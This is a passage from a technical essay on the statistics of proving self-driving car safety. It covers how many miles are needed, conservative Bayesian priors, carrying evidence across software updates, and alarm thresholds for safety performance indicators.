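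The first figure is only 275 million miles because a fleet with the human fatality rate would average three deaths over that distance, which is easy to tell apart from zero. That distance is enough only if the fleet has no deaths, and a fleet 20% safer than human drivers has about a 9% chance of that. For an 80% chance, it would have to be about 13 times safer. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

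Injury and crash thresholds require less driving than death thresholds because injuries and crashes are about 70 and 170 times as common as deaths. Waymo, the robotaxi company, passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is more than every injury and crash distance in the table and less than every death distance. A large commercial fleet can reach the first death distance within a few years of service if it has no deaths, but the distances in the billions would take much longer. Even the first is out of reach for a small test fleet. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

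### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers first met this problem in aviation. In the early 1990s, the most frequently quoted safety requirement was that a critical system on a civil airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. The requirement was not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system meeting it would still have about a 0.1 probability of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

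By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below one per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years for one aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies of the system running around the clock, the first failure would occur after 114 years on average. Reliably distinguishing the system from one ten times worse would require waiting for a third failure, which takes 342 years on average.

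Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a system run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. The observer therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of another billion. Likewise, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. The same starting point also gives a 95% bound of 3/*n*, so the choice between Bayesian and classical statistics hardly matters when the observer has no other evidence.

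An observer with strong prior beliefs can accept a much shorter test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand hours. That person essentially has to believe the median is a million hours before the test starts.

Road thresholds are less demanding than aviation ones. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about one per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the aviation figure of one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not claim a universal limit on what testing can demonstrate, and in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object to readers who credit them with a fixed number. What engineers can demonstrate depends on the claim, the confidence they want and the testing they can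 pay for. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted.

An independent backup system can reduce the mileage needed, because the controller itself can then be less reliable. Suppose an independent emergency-braking system catches 99% of a learned controller's potentially fatal failures. To match the human death rate, the controller could then have one such failure per 0.9 million miles, which takes only about 2.75 million miles without one to demonstrate. Demonstrating the 99% would take another 300 consecutive successful interventions. Both thresholds suit an SPI well, and a company could collect the evidence in months.

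As with the runway barriers, the arithmetic holds only if the two systems fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even separately written programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Butler and Finelli add that testing for independence takes a great deal of data, because joint failures are as rare as the failures that the whole system must avoid. Proving independence from driving data alone would therefore again take hundreds of millions of miles. Physical separation and different kinds of sensor make independence more plausible, but that argument rests on the design rather than on driving data.

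IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The distances above depend on the assumptions Schäbe and Braband made for a steady failure rate: the software and environment do not change, and failures are independent. All of these assumptions are harder to justify for a learned controller, and departures from them usually increase the distance required.

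**Fixed software.** Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives a new release every month. If each release is judged only on its own miles, even one with no deaths can be shown with 95% confidence only to cause fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. No release could therefore be shown to match the human death rate, however many years the fleet runs. A month is long enough for injuries, since a release could have two reported injuries and still be below the human rate with 95% confidence. The company could instead add the records of all the releases together, but that assumes the newest is no worse than the average of the others. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to change, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. Other methods can carry some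 of the evidence across an update.

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of roads, so a bound on it applies only to that mix. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, 270 million in quiet suburbs and 30 million downtown, the upper bound on its overall death rate is 1 per 100 million miles. The downtown miles alone support a bound of only 10 per 100 million. If the company then shifts to half suburbs and half downtown, the data no longer rule out an average of 5 per 100 million, even though the software hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. With an opaque network, it is hard even to tell which differences count as a new environment.

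Independence fails in two ways. Successive decisions by one car overlap, like the cone detector's camera frames, and for that reason *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* calls the assumption "only approximate, at best". Every car in a fleet also runs the same network, so if a city introduces a new style of temporary lane marking that the network misreads, a hundred cars can meet it on the same morning. If failures come in bursts of five on average, the bursts are only a fifth as frequent as the failures, and the chance of a clean record by luck over the same distance rises to e^(−pn/5). The required distance then rises from 3/*p* to 15/*p*. For deaths, that is nearly 1.4 billion miles instead of 275 million.

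Clustering also means that repeated miles provide less evidence than new ones. A thousand trips past the same junction at the same hour test only a small set of inputs. If the controller is deterministic and the inputs barely differ, most of those trips add no evidence. If its responses vary from run to run, the repeats are slightly more informative, because each is another sample of the controller's possible responses.

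The threshold may also change over time. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013. A fleet needs 173 million miles without a death to show that it matches the 1994 rate, and 275 million to show that it matches the 2013 rate. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known constant and say that allowing for its uncertainty would require more miles for every comparison.

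### Objections

Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that the test measures the wrong thing, mainly because a car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones. It concludes that regulators can learn most of what they need from crash and injury rates after a few million miles.

That is a reasonable bet, and leading indicators depend on a similar one, but it depends on the ratio of deaths to injuries. Human drivers in 2013 caused roughly one death for every 70 reported injuries. Suppose a fleet injures people at half the human rate, but its remaining failures are mostly cases in which it never saw the pedestrian and did not brake, so that there is one death for every 20 injuries. Its death rate would then be about 1.9 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Driverless Future accepts that the ratio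 will differ for machines, but questions why a car that causes few injuries would cause many deaths. This would happen if a controller drove smoothly and carefully around everything it detected but failed to detect a rare class of objects, and injury counts alone cannot rule that out.

According to the site, miles are also the wrong unit, because a company can collect easy ones on interstate highways, which had about a quarter of American driving in 2015 but only about 12% of the fatal accidents. Counting intersections would reflect difficulty better. This criticism is right, and SPIs can address it because their thresholds can use any unit, such as the late detections per 1,000 crosswalk encounters in the robotaxi example. Another correction, which has less effect, is to count fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock count deaths, but one crash can kill several people. With 2015 data, counting fatal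 crashes gives a requirement of 291 million miles without one.

Another argument is that a self-driving fleet's failure rate is not constant, because when one car fails, the developer can repair every car at once or ground them all. Grounding limits the number of people a bad fleet can hurt, which is an advantage over most products, but it doesn't provide evidence beforehand that the fleet is safe. Repairs lower the failure rate on average, but the gains shrink because the most common faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times the estimate at that point by the 130th.

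Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that RAND and others estimated that billions of miles were needed because they approximated crash counts with a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when the counts are low. He requires the upper 95% limit on the ratio of the fleet's fatal-crash rate to the human rate to be below one, using a method suited to counts between zero and ten. For fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, he finds that the required miles are "only in the millions". For Sweden, where human drivers have few fatal crashes, he gets 1.9 billion.

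Young is right about RAND's Gaussian approximation, but correcting it does not shorten the test. For a fleet that halves the human death rate, RAND's formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing, while an exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion. Young and RAND differ mostly because they ask different questions. Young's "Vision Zero" objective concerns fleets with hardly any fatal crashes, which is close to RAND's first question. RAND answered that with 275 million miles, without using a Gaussian. When there are no fatal crashes, Young's method needs somewhat fewer miles, about 2.3/*p* rather than 3/*p*, where *p* is the death rate per mile. At the national average RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is still 211 million miles. So Young's "millions" must mean hundreds of millions, or his human rates are well above that average.

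The complaint that RAND's assumptions are simplistic came up again in December 2025, in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, thought RAND had plugged numbers into a basic formula and might have chosen the conclusion first. He also asked why it assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400.

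Jones's arithmetic is correct, but Lorenzo Strigini, the co-author of the 1993 paper, replied that it doesn't address RAND's question, which was whether test driving can justify letting a vehicle onto the roads in large numbers. Putting 100,000 cars on the roads would already be the mass release. He compared the problem to certifying airliners. Aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most large types have had low accident rates, but at certification they have to decide whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many passengers before someone corrects the design.

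Strigini agreed with Philip Koopman that the calculation's assumptions are normally wrong. Koopman had listed software updates, changing environments and a human baseline that companies can cherry-pick. Strigini argued that the calculation is still useful because it describes the best case. If a claim fails when every mile counts in full, it will not succeed when some miles count for less. This defence works for the clean-record distances, which are minimums for anyone who relies on driving alone. It would not work against a company with good evidence from another source. Strigini acknowledges that such evidence exists, since nobody develops a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. He, Zhao and colleagues therefore later studied how much the miles add to that confidence.

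## How earlier evidence and software updates change the calculation

The rule of three ignores what engineers already know about a car from simulation, design reviews and track tests. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but the usual calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and no engineer has one. A team might be 90% confident that its car causes fewer than one death per nine billion miles, yet not know how to divide that 90% among the lower rates. Choosing a convenient curve adds beliefs that nobody holds, and those beliefs can determine the result when the record contains few or no failures.

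Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the partial statement. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records that contain failures and applied it to self-driving cars, using three inputs. The engineering goal is the failure rate the developers try to reach. The prior confidence is the probability, before any road driving, that they have reached it. The floor is a failure rate no car could go below, because tyres burst and engines fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many complete priors fit these inputs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the driving. Anyone who accepts the inputs and the statistical model can be at least that confident.

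### The worst prior for a clean record

When the fleet has had no failures, the worst prior contains only two possible failure rates. Call the claimed limit *p*, the goal *g* and the prior confidence *θ*. The car has rate *g* with probability *θ*, and a rate just above *p* with probability 1 − *θ*. Any other bad car would be easier to catch, since a much higher rate would probably have produced a failure by now. Any better good car would gain more from a clean record. The clean miles then change the odds on the claim as follows:

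*odds after n clean miles = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − g)n)*

Suppose the claim is that a fleet's death rate is no worse than the human rate, *p*, of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal, *g*, is a rate 100 times lower. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to rise by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.11 (0.747) by *p* − *g* (1.079 per 100 million miles) gives 69 million miles, compared with 275 million by the rule of three.

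With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, the driving has to multiply them by 171, and the distance is 476 million miles. The formula extends easily to other goals. These are the clean miles needed for 95% confidence in matching human drivers:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Goal 100 times better than humans | Goal 10 times better | Goal twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
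| 10% | 476 million | 524 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 300 million | 540 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 159 million | 286 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 76 million | 137 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is a warning because an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road evidence to meet the test's 95% target. Even in the row above, 69 million clean miles do little more than double the odds, so most of the confidence was there at the start.

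Relaxing the goal from 100 times better than humans to 10 times better adds only 7 million miles at 90% confidence. A company therefore gains almost nothing by claiming the stricter goal, and it should choose one it can justify.

However, the goal limits what the company can later claim. Suppose it wants to show that the rate is at most half the goal. Being 90% confident that the rate is at or below the goal is compatible with a prior that puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal. Under that prior, the stricter claim has probability zero, and no amount of driving can raise it. The company would first need other grounds for some confidence in the stricter rate. It can show a limit slightly above the goal, but at 90% prior confidence, any limit less than about a third above the goal takes more miles than the rule of three requires.

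### After a death

After a single death, the worst prior puts the good car's death rate at the floor instead of the goal. Zhao and colleagues set that floor at one death per million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death counts as heavily as possible against the hypothesis that the car is good.

They illustrate this with a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. With 90% prior confidence, the two-point formula requires 186 million miles if there are no deaths and 3.88 billion, about 21 times as many, if there is one. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally plausible requires 1.15 billion miles after one death.

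Much of that gap comes from the floor. If the floor were one death per thousand billion miles, the requirement would drop to about 2.2 billion miles, although nobody could observe the difference between the two floors. The figure is a valid worst case for the stated inputs, but a regulator should not treat it as a measurement of how much extra driving is needed after a death.

A company is also likely to redesign its software after a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that the redesign could make the earlier data obsolete. Routine updates raise the same problem far more often.

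### Carrying miles over to a new release

Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and each software release lasts eight weeks. If no one dies in a release's 32 million miles, that record bounds its death rate only at about 8.6 times the human rate. Even an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the release meets the goal of being 100 times better than humans would then be only 92.7% sure that it at least matches them.

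The obvious remedy is to count the previous release's miles too. Zhao and colleagues allow this if the assessor can put a number on one more belief, the probability that the new version, B, is no worse than the old version, A. Suppose A has driven 69 million clean miles, the assessor began 90% confident that A met the goal, and the confidence that B is no worse is 99%. The worst prior now has three cases:

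| Worst-case possibility | Weight before driving | Weight after A's 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are exactly at the goal | 0.89 | 0.883 |
| Both versions are slightly worse than human drivers | 0.10 | 0.047 |
| A is almost perfect and B is slightly worse than human drivers | 0.01 | 0.010 |

A's record halves the weight of the middle row but leaves the bottom row unchanged, because an almost perfect A would produce the same record. Confidence in B is therefore 0.883 divided by 0.940, or 94%, and B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to reach 95%. The example fleet would drive those in under five weeks.

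At 80% confidence that B is no worse, the bottom row starts at 0.20 and B needs about 177 million miles (Zhao and colleagues give "around 170 million"). Driving that far takes 44 weeks, but the release lasts only eight. Extending A's record barely helps, because B's requirement never drops below about 160 million miles and starts to rise again once A has more than roughly 360 million clean miles. It rises because a very long clean record makes it more likely that A is the almost perfect car in the bottom row, where B is unsafe.

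B needs 177 million miles when A, with no predecessor, needed only 69 million, because the assessor started with 90% confidence in A's design but has only a comparison with A to support B. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, also consider an assessor who has 90% confidence in each version separately. They round the human rate to one death per 100 million miles, which makes the requirement for a version on its own 75.5 million miles. If A has that many clean miles and the assessor is 95% confident that B is no worse, their formulas require about 79 million miles of B when the assessor has 90% confidence only in A, and about 51 million when the assessor has it in both. A's miles therefore reduce the driving B needs by a third in the second case and not at all in the first.

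### Is the new version really no worse?

That whole calculation depends on the comparison between versions, and Salako and colleagues list several ways to justify it. The strongest is to leave the old system unchanged and add an independent safety monitor. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Fixing a known defect is weaker support, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Using a better development process is weaker still, because a good process can occasionally produce a bad product.

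Retraining a network doesn't fit the monitor pattern, because the new release can fail in situations that the old one handled well. If a company argued from its release history instead, it would need 300 successive releases that did not make the car worse to show, by the rule of three, with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 do. At one release every eight weeks, that would take 46 years. The company would also have to know that none of the 300 had a higher death rate, and 32 million miles per release is too few to show that.

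The 99% figure is therefore hard to defend for a retrained driving network, at least from road records. Regression tests and replays of recorded traffic may be better evidence for the situations they cover. Even if each update has only a 1% chance of having made the car worse, after six updates confidence that the latest release is no worse than the first may be as low as 94%.

The same formulas apply when the software stays fixed and the ODD changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and continues into spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as wet roads in the dark, make up 14% of scenarios in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, which supports 90% confidence that the change does no harm. For a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 scenarios,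 they estimate that 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer ones. The benefit levels off as the earlier record grows.

This transfer works only when the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. A company that moves from downtown streets to quiet suburbs can make that argument, but companies usually expand from the suburbs to downtown. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Strigini also studied software changes, in papers from 2022 (with Salako) and 2024. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the 2024 paper shows that operating data from before a change can strengthen claims when data from afterwards are scarce, given some prior confidence that the system is free of faults. The 2026 study considers a change of season but leaves software changes for future work.

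### Growing a fleet in stages

A company that has just begun driving can ask whether its fleet will get through the next few months without a mishap, which is a more modest question than what bound it can put on the death rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use that question to decide how fast a fleet may grow. Driving without a mishap justifies a limited amount of further driving, which, if it is also free of mishaps, justifies more. They call the amount that the record supports the confidence horizon.

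How far ahead an assessor can predict clean driving depends on the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. To be 95% confident of as much clean driving again, the assessor needs a prior of 82%. The required prior rises to 92% for five times as much and to about 95% for a hundred times as much, where the record contributes almost nothing. This matches the bottom row of the mileage table.

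A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. With a 92% prior, one year without a mishap supports another five years of driving if the fleet stays the same size, but only about 17 months if the company adds cars at a steady rate. If the company quadruples production after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. For an SPI that allows no mishaps, a company could therefore require a review before the fleet drives beyond its current horizon.

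The method can justify only a limited amount of learned driving on public roads. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that such a system is free of dangerous faults, so they instead start from 80% confidence that its accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. For the first million kilometres, this gives almost the same result as 80% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If the requirement is 90% confidence in no mishaps, a test fleet can grow from one car to three after a month without mishaps, and to nine after a second. After a third such month, the 13 car-months without mishaps support running nine cars for another 4.3 months.

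Beyond that early phase, frequent upgrades break the assumption that the car stays the same. A single mishap also removes all the confidence gained, and even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have one. Bishop and colleagues consider this total loss of confidence reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but acknowledge that the method is inadequate later.

### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

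All these calculations assume the recorded failure count is accurate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, Salako and Muhammad examine the effect of logs that record a failure but not its type. Their example is a monitor that checks the driving software's plans and either allows each one or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real hazard.

Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it makes a very large one. Salako and Muhammad assume 90% prior confidence that the monitor makes fewer than about one wrong decision in nine billion, and ask how many more correct decisions after a failure would restore 95% confidence in the limit that the earlier record supported. If the failure comes after roughly 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who doesn't know its type needs about 10 billion more. An assessor who knows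 the type, and believes that neither of the two possible types can be vanishingly rare, needs about 10,000 billion. If this assessor can set a minimum rate only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

The few failures of a good monitor might be almost all of one kind, so a failure of the other kind in the log is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. A log that merges the two kinds hides this evidence, and an assessor who applies the worst-case method to it still ends up too optimistic. The method is guaranteed to be conservative only for the data and statistical model that the assessor puts in. The assessor can avoid this problem by calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two kinds and using the lowest result.

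The infinite requirement is an extreme result of the missing floor, much like the billions of miles after one death, and few engineers would act on it. Even without that result, an SPI that counts "wrong monitor decisions" should be split into two, one for needless interventions and one for missed hazards. Missed hazards are the errors that hurt people, but they are harder to count because someone has to reconstruct what would have happened.

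Salako and Muhammad also repeat their calculation for an assessor who is unsure whether successive decisions are independent. As the failure-free record grows, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions could have produced the same record. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that confidence in an AV's safety can grow towards certainty when the record includes a few failures, because an occasional failure is a sign that the driving was not all in easy conditions.

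### Can anyone defend the prior?

A 90% prior cuts the required test distance by three quarters, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as the mileage evidence. For conventional safety systems, an assessor can ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Learned controllers have no such history, and confirming that even one fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues therefore look to simulation and to conventional checkers that run beside the network and that engineers can verify by established methods. Bishop and colleagues caution that how well a monitor works can only be estimated for the particular car it monitors.

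Test drivers take over from the software less often as it matures, and Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reported takeovers to forecast this trend. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests but unsuitable for safety claims. The takeover rate can fall overall even if some updates make the software worse, and the model would not reflect a bad update until the next failure. Drivers also sometimes take over needlessly or miss dangers. A trend could in principle supply a prior if forecasts made with 99% confidence had proved right about 99% of the time, but researchers have seldom tested these models at such high confidence levels.

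That leaves expert judgement, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, thought would inevitably keep an important role. Formal elicitation, in which experts state how surprised they would be by various outcomes, makes the judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias. Salako and Muhammad cite its use in American nuclear risk assessment, but add that it does not reveal a pre-existing true prior. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, say that how to calculate the combined effect of such doubts is "very much a research topic".

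Experts also tend to argue about the claimed failure probability, which can have little effect on the average risk. *How to reason about Risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a system with a claimed failure probability of one in a billion, 99% confidence in the claim, and a failure probability of one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The average probability of failure on the next use is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Similarly, if a car has a 90% chance of being 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance of being ten times more dangerous, its average death rate is about the human rate. Raising the goal to a thousand times safer would hardly change that. Assessors should focus on how likely the safety claim is to be wrong, and how dangerous the system would be if it is.

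Strigini judges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims remain hard to prove even with these refinements. For deaths, 90% confidence in a learned controller is currently a judgement that reasonable assessors could dispute, and a company that relies on it should publish the 476 million miles figure alongside the 69 million.

Disagreement about the prior matters much less for more common events. If the limit is the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles and the goal is one-tenth of that, an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal needs about 1.1 million miles without a reported injury, and one with 10% needs about 7.4 million. A fleet that meets the goal has a better than even chance of driving 7.4 million miles without a reported injury, which would take less than two weeks at four million miles a week. Both assessors could then accept the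 injury claim well before the next release, even if they still disagreed about the prior.

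## How well a threshold detects that risk has risen

An assessor who accepted a claim before release must keep checking whether it is still true. An SPI does this by repeating one comparison on new data, so the company is in effect rerunning the same statistical test. Each run can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or fail to raise one when the risk has risen.

Suppose a safety case claims that a certain event, such as a car stopping unexpectedly in a live lane, happens at most once per million miles, and the fleet drives a million miles a week. If the true rate is exactly at that limit, the weekly count averages one, but chance moves it around. When events are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the count follows the Poisson distribution, where *m* is the average weekly count:

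*P(k events in a week) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!*

With an average of one, 37% of weeks have no event, 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three and 1.9% have four or more. A company that treated every week with more than one event as a violation would have violations in 26% of weeks while its claim was true. So it sets the alarm higher, at four events:

| True rate per million miles | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average wait for an alarm |
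|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 11 years |
| 1 (the claimed limit) | 1.9% | 53 weeks |
| 2 | 14% | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 35% | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 99% | 1 week |

This alarm detects a very large rise in the event rate almost at once, but a moderate rise slowly. If the rate doubles, the alarm takes seven weeks on average to sound, and in that time the fleet has about seven more events than the claim allows. That may be tolerable if the events are blocked lanes, but not if they are injured pedestrians. If each software release lasts eight weeks, a release that doubles the rate has a 29% chance of being replaced before any alarm sounds.

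### Speed against certainty

The company can wait for more data. Over eight weeks, it expects eight events if the true rate is at the claimed limit. If it sets the alarm at 15 events, the chance of a false alarm in the whole period is 1.7%. The chance of detecting a doubled rate is 63%, and a tripled rate 98%. The weekly alarm, run for the same eight weeks, would detect a doubled rate 71% of the time, but its chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%.

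The drawback of pooling is delay. Engineers can raise the alarm at the fifteenth event without waiting until the eighth week, but if the rate has tripled, that event arrives after about five weeks on average, compared with three for the weekly alarm. Pooling also dilutes a change that comes partway through the period. If the rate doubles at the start of the fifth week, the expected total is only 12, and the chance of an alarm falls to 23%. For the same reason, a pooled count should never combine events from two software releases.

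A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids fixed windows. Each week the engineers add the number of events to a running total and subtract 1.5. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, and if it reaches 4, they raise the alarm. If the weekly counts are 2, 3, 1, 3 and 3, the totals are 0.5, 2, 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so the alarm comes in the fifth week, although no single week had four events. When the event rate is exactly at the claimed limit, this chart gives a false alarm about every 122 weeks on average. It detects a doubled rate after about 7.5 weeks, which is half a week later than the weekly alarm, but it gives fewer than half as many false alarms.

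The weekly subtraction comes from the same odds calculation that measures how much a clean record supports a claim. An event is twice as likely at a doubled rate, so each one doubles the odds that the rate has doubled. Each million miles divides those odds by about 2.7, because a doubled rate would be expected to produce one more event over that distance. The two effects cancel at 1.44 events per million miles, rounded to 1.5 in the chart. A sequential test uses these odds directly. It stops with an alarm when they become high enough and can also stop with an all-clear when they become low enough, so it uses only as much driving as it needs to reach a decision.

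Like the mileage requirements, these figures assume independent events. If events come in bursts of five, the weekly alarm sounds every five or six weeks even if the event rate is no higher than claimed. Engineers should investigate each burst anyway, but to get a meaningful false-alarm rate they should count bursts rather than individual events.

### A hundred indicators at once

A safety case for a robotaxi may have many SPIs. With 100 SPIs, each at its claimed limit and using the four-event alarm, the company should expect about two false alarms a week, and at least one in 85% of weeks. Each alarm starts a root cause analysis, and after ninety false alarms in a row, engineers will probably not look hard at the next alarm, even if it is real.

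Raising every alarm threshold from four events to six cuts false alarms across all 100 SPIs to one every 17 weeks. But a doubled event rate then has only a 1.7% chance of being caught in a given week, and the average wait is more than a year. Pooling eight weeks of data works better, with 1.7 false alarms across the 100 SPIs every eight weeks, compared with 15 from the weekly four-event alarms. Safety margin helps even more. If the true rates are half the claimed limits, the weekly four-event alarms together produce about one false alarm every six weeks.

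The hundred SPIs are not independent either, because one wet week or one bad release can raise dozens of counts together. If they were independent, six or more would alarm by chance in only about 1% of weeks, so investigators should look for what the alarms in such a cluster have in common before examining them one at a time.

### Why deaths cannot serve

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are so rare that they produce almost no data. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At the human rate, a fleet driving that much would average about one death every 23 weeks.

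If the company counts deaths for a full year, in which it would expect 2.3 at the human rate, and sets the alarm at six, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If the death rate doubled, four or five people would be expected to die that year, and the chance of the alarm going off would be only 31%. If the fleet's normal death rate were a tenth of the human one, it could rise tenfold before it reached the claimed limit.

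Minor crashes are frequent enough for a threshold to detect a doubled rate quickly. Waymo reported 648 crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, or about 13.5 a week, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. If mileage were constant, an alarm set at 22 crashes a week would go off by chance in 2% of weeks and would catch a doubled rate in the first week 86% of the time. However, only about 10.7% of the Waymo collisions reported between June 2025 and May 2026 injured anyone, according to *Data*, a news article on the company's record in Phoenix. In 43% of its collisions across all cities, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. An SPI based on all reported crashes therefore mostly measures minor crashes, and it gives early warning of serious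 harm only if serious harm rises along with them.

### Do leading indicators predict crashes?

Near misses and hard braking supply counts within days, but they have the same problem, so researchers have compared them with crash records.

The largest recent test, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compared hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Researchers at Google, Virginia Tech and two other universities used data from cars connected to Android Auto to find where drivers braked harder than a set limit. California's local roads had roughly 4,000 hard-braking events for every crash. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, and the link was statistically significant in a regression model that also allowed for road type, lanes and ramps.

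The link between hard braking and crashes was strong enough to matter only in Virginia. The model uses the logarithm of the braking rate. If that logarithm is natural, the coefficients imply that a segment with twice as much hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1.4% more in California. In California, a ramp multiplied the crash rate by about 3.5. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the states to traffic, road design and driving habits, and warn that it matters when interpreting the results. The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from previous years, so the study can only reflect conditions that stay roughly the same for years.

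*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a smaller study with a seemingly more impressive result. It compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights and found a strong rank correlation, especially for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Eight junctions is a very small sample, and both studies compare places rather than vehicles. A badly designed merge makes everyone brake and causes crashes whoever is driving, whereas an SPI has to indicate whether crashes rise when the software changes and the roads stay the same.

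There is some evidence that hard braking by automated cars is itself a hazard. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In 2023, NHTSA investigated Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after complaints about inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end crashes, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. Here the braking caused the crash because the driver behind could not stop in time, whereas Li and colleagues interpret hard braking by human drivers as an attempt to avoid a crash. The crash rate associated with a given amount of hard braking could therefore be quite different for automated cars and human drivers.

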